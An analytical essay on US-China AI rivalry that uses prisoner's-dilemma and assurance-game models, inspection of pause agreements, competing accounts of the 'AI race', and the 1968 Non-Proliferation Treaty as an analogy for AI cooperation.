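In the prisoner's dilemma, each power does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing yields a payoff of 4 and restraint yields 3. If the other races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trusting the other power more does not change the choice, because if it holds back with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is always higher by 1.

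The assurance game reverses the order of the two best outcomes, so each power prefers joint restraint to racing alone, perhaps because an AI built in a hurry could escape its maker's control. If *p* is the probability that the other power holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/2. A power that thinks the other will probably hold back should therefore hold back too. If each thinks the other will probably race, both will race, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

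Early detection makes restraint less risky. A power that quickly discovers its rival is racing can start again before it falls far behind, so restraining alone might be worth 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 3.5*p*, which exceeds the value of racing, 1 + 2*p*, when *p* is above 1/3. Inspectors could therefore make restraint worthwhile by limiting the damage from misplaced trust, even if neither side was confident of the other's good faith.

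The same improvement would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the 0.5 from holding back alone is still less than the 1 from racing too, and the lone racer still gets 4. Detection has to reduce the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose a power that catches its rival cheating in time will also race, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. If the chance of this is *d*, the cheat's average payoff is 4 − 3*d*. Once *d* reaches 1/3, cheating is no better than joint restraint, which gives each power 3.

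In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a fuller model on this principle. It keeps the prisoner's dilemma but lets the powers pay for monitoring. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. That would deter a government that weighs gains against losses, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

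The agreement becomes harder to maintain over time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up secretly with a leader that has paused. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts a year into it needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Monitors then have less time to find the programme, so they need a higher chance of finding it each month, which costs more. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to almost 32 months, while doubling it means that the two sides never agree. These figures depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. But any real pause during which data centres kept growing would face the same problem, so its inspection rules would have to become stricter over time.

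### Which game fits AI?

How well the rivalry explains the cooperation depends partly on whether governments care more about their own safety or about their position relative to a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes they care more about relative position. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses AI development alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger of losing control of AI lies in the future, so both countries race.

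Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who believes AI is powerful enough to justify a race should also fear the race. If superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, one that escaped control could also destroy the country that built it. A rival that saw superintelligence coming might also attack the data centres first. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. By the same calculation as before, the probability that the other side restrains itself only has to exceed 1/9 for restraint to be the better choice.

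*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) changes the payoffs more gradually. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma and lowers the value of a joint race because of its dangers, which gives the first set of payoffs in the table. It then questions whether a winner could dominate, since the winner might need a very long lead and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. That lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.

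Doubts about victory are not enough to produce an assurance game. They make restraint as good as racing against a rival that restrains, but racing is still better if there is any chance that the rival races. A government also has to believe that racing alone would leave it worse off than joint restraint, or that its own restraint would make the other side more likely to follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for the latter, on the grounds that one country's race gives the other a reason to start.

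*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how harmful leaders must think a loss of control would be before restraint becomes stable. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and measures the harm relative to the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable rivals, with a winner that takes everything and little doubt about the technology, the threshold is about 1.6. Both race below that level. Above it, joint restraint is stable if each trusts the other, and above about 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. If the winner gains less, at 0.7 on the paper's scale instead of 1, the first threshold falls to 0.8. The rivalry can therefore change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as leaders' views of the danger change, even if the technology stays the same.

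A large American lead could make an AI agreement easier to police but harder to get China to sign. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, says that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. Gan's model gives this some support, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, leaving monitors little time. But in the formula from Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, because the follower has more to gain from cutting corners.

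No single game covers all of AI policy. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. It treats standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which both sides gain from making the same choice. The idea that one rivalry can contain several games is old. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

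This variety of games fits the record better than a single game would. Washington and Beijing have agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches and to warn each other of AI incidents, where neither gains much by cheating. They have not agreed to limit chips or advanced models, where a lead is valuable. It is still unclear which game applies to advanced models, but American officials talk as if it were a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter if China won implies that racing is worth a great deal and restraint very little.

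### Are the two countries in the same race?

All these games assume that both powers want the same prize. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks they are competing for several. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre describe five races: to develop the best models, to use AI in national security, to spread it through the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both should avoid. The United States leads narrowly in developing the best models, but its position in the other races is less secure.

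In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted on QOSHE, Kahl expects an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, each ahead in different things. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. China, however, is better placed to put AI into factories and machines and to sell cheaper systems abroad.

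In related testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, said that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, science and government rather than aiming for AGI. China's industry concentrates on making models efficient, getting people to use them and building them into robots and vehicles, partly by choice and partly by necessity. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and AGI.

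Chan also acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities by August, though it was not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Chan's description of Chinese policy is therefore well supported for now, but it could go out of date quickly. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near and decisive, they could redirect money and chips to a few laboratories.

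People who see one overriding contest have a serious argument that a lead in the intelligence of models would grow by itself. Anthropic also lists several fronts (the intelligence of models, their use at home, their distribution abroad and political stability), but it ranks intelligence first because the best models can speed up research in chips, weapons and medicine, and increasingly in AI itself. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and it wants tighter controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

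On this view, what China's policymakers say they want matters less, because a country that neglected frontier AI to put robots in factories would fall behind in robots too once its rival's models could design better ones. In Gan's scenario for how this might happen, AI speeds up its own development so much that the second half of the path from automated programming to AI better than any scientist takes about three months. A six-month lag, which looks small today, would be longer than that.

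Anthropic would benefit commercially from keeping Chinese competitors short of chips. Chhabra (2025), who moved from the Biden White House to Anthropic, made a similar case to the Senate, centered on access to advanced chips. This commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who do not share it.

Critics mostly dispute that a technical lead would bring lasting power. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years and argues that competitors would copy AGI as well. It puts the gap between the best US and Chinese models at two to three months, less than Epoch AI and the US government's testers found. The Council on Foreign Relations asks what a country could do with a six-month lead that would permanently change its position. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on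 US-China AI Competition* doubts that the outcome will be settled within two years and notes that Anthropic's chief executive published an earlier version of the two scenarios in January 2025.

Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, so the two camps are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether leads grow or shrink. If AI research speeds itself up faster than rivals can copy, steal or distil the results, the first premise could prove right even without a finish line. If copying keeps pace, Kahl's description of several races fits better.

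The dispute matters for cooperation because each kind of race calls for different partners. A race to AGI gives Washington good reason to court Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make chips or the machines for producing them, but it gives neither power much reason to court Lesotho. In a race to supply the world, both have reason to court Lesotho too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described that race when he said, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Much of the two powers' diplomacy in Africa, Central Asia and Latin America makes more sense as a contest for customers and influence than as a search for decisive power.

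### Other explanations

In December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200, the company's second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. Commercial interest explains this decision, but the rivalry does not, because a government convinced that computing power decides everything would be unlikely to sell it to its rival. The American aim is commercial as well as strategic. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Werbach quotes, described it as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware", which means having American products do as much of the world's AI work as possible.

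Companies can also use security arguments to keep out competitors. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) compares proposals to ban Chinese models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. But commercial interests don't explain everything either, since successive administrations have kept export controls even though Nvidia would sell more chips without them.

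Development needs explain much of WAICO's programme. In an interview for *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl said that American investment goes mainly to countries that are rich, populous or important to the supply chain. Poor countries may need roads, power stations and telephone networks before a data centre is any use, and Chinese companies can build all of these with state support. A government can accept this help without taking a view on the rivalry. But need alone is a poor predictor of which countries signed. Nigeria and Egypt have many of the same needs as Kenya and Ethiopia but have joined neither grouping.

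Regional ties predict WAICO membership better than the rivalry does. All ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) except India have signed the WAICO agreement. So have seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), while two others chose Pax Silica. The two bodies account for 16 of WAICO's 37 known signatories, and both existed long before governments competed over AI. China seems to have recruited first among neighbours and governments it already met regularly. Regional ties are hard to separate from rivalry in the SCO, which is partly a product of distrust of American power, but easier to separate in ASEAN, whose members include American allies.

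Domestic politics best explains why Washington turned against the kind of UN and military texts it had supported in 2024, since the American president had changed and China's position had changed much less. Kulacki (2025) argues in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that technology companies gave Trump money and political support in return for freedom from regulation, and that a story about racing China helps justify that freedom. Roussel and colleagues recognise as a weakness that their model treats each country as one player, even though a governing party also has to win the next election.

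Domestic politics explains less about US chip policy, because three administrations in a row have restricted China's access to chips. If a future administration returned to the UN's work on AI but kept the chip controls, that would suggest that domestic politics better explains American behaviour in international forums, while rivalry better explains American behaviour in trade.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

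People who hope for AI agreements often point to the Cold War. Kahl cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that Washington and Moscow could cooperate when they shared an interest. Countries began signing it in July 1968, less than six years after the Cuban missile crisis. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they gained, among other things, a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

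The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is strong evidence against the idea that cooperation must divide along the same lines as great powers. Members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact both joined it, during a more hostile rivalry than today's. The rivalry even helped, since the Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and the United States feared being drawn into a nuclear war started by a smaller country. The treaty also didn't need every major power at the beginning, as China and France stayed out until 1992.

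The United States and the Soviet Union found a shared interest more easily, though, because both wanted other countries to do without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China each want other countries to use their AI. Washington and Beijing could still agree to keep certain AI capabilities from terrorists and criminals, but a treaty against the spread of AI itself would defeat both governments' export policies.

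Nuclear weapons were also easier to inspect than AI. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure and seal, and producing either takes large plants. Katzke and Futerman cite research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need enormous and visible data centres, but concede this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed much the same.

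Governments controlled nuclear weapons directly, but private companies build most advanced AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A treaty between the superpowers would have to slow the companies as well, and Kahl doubts that either government would force them to.

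The exchange of access for safeguards is the part of the 1968 bargain that carries over best. MacCarthy proposes that independent auditors test every model, American or Chinese, for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, using standards from a neutral body. Models that passed could compete everywhere. Developing countries would get the choice of suppliers they have asked for, and each power would have some assurance about the other's products. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release. Both governments would also have to accept the same results, which neither has offered to do.
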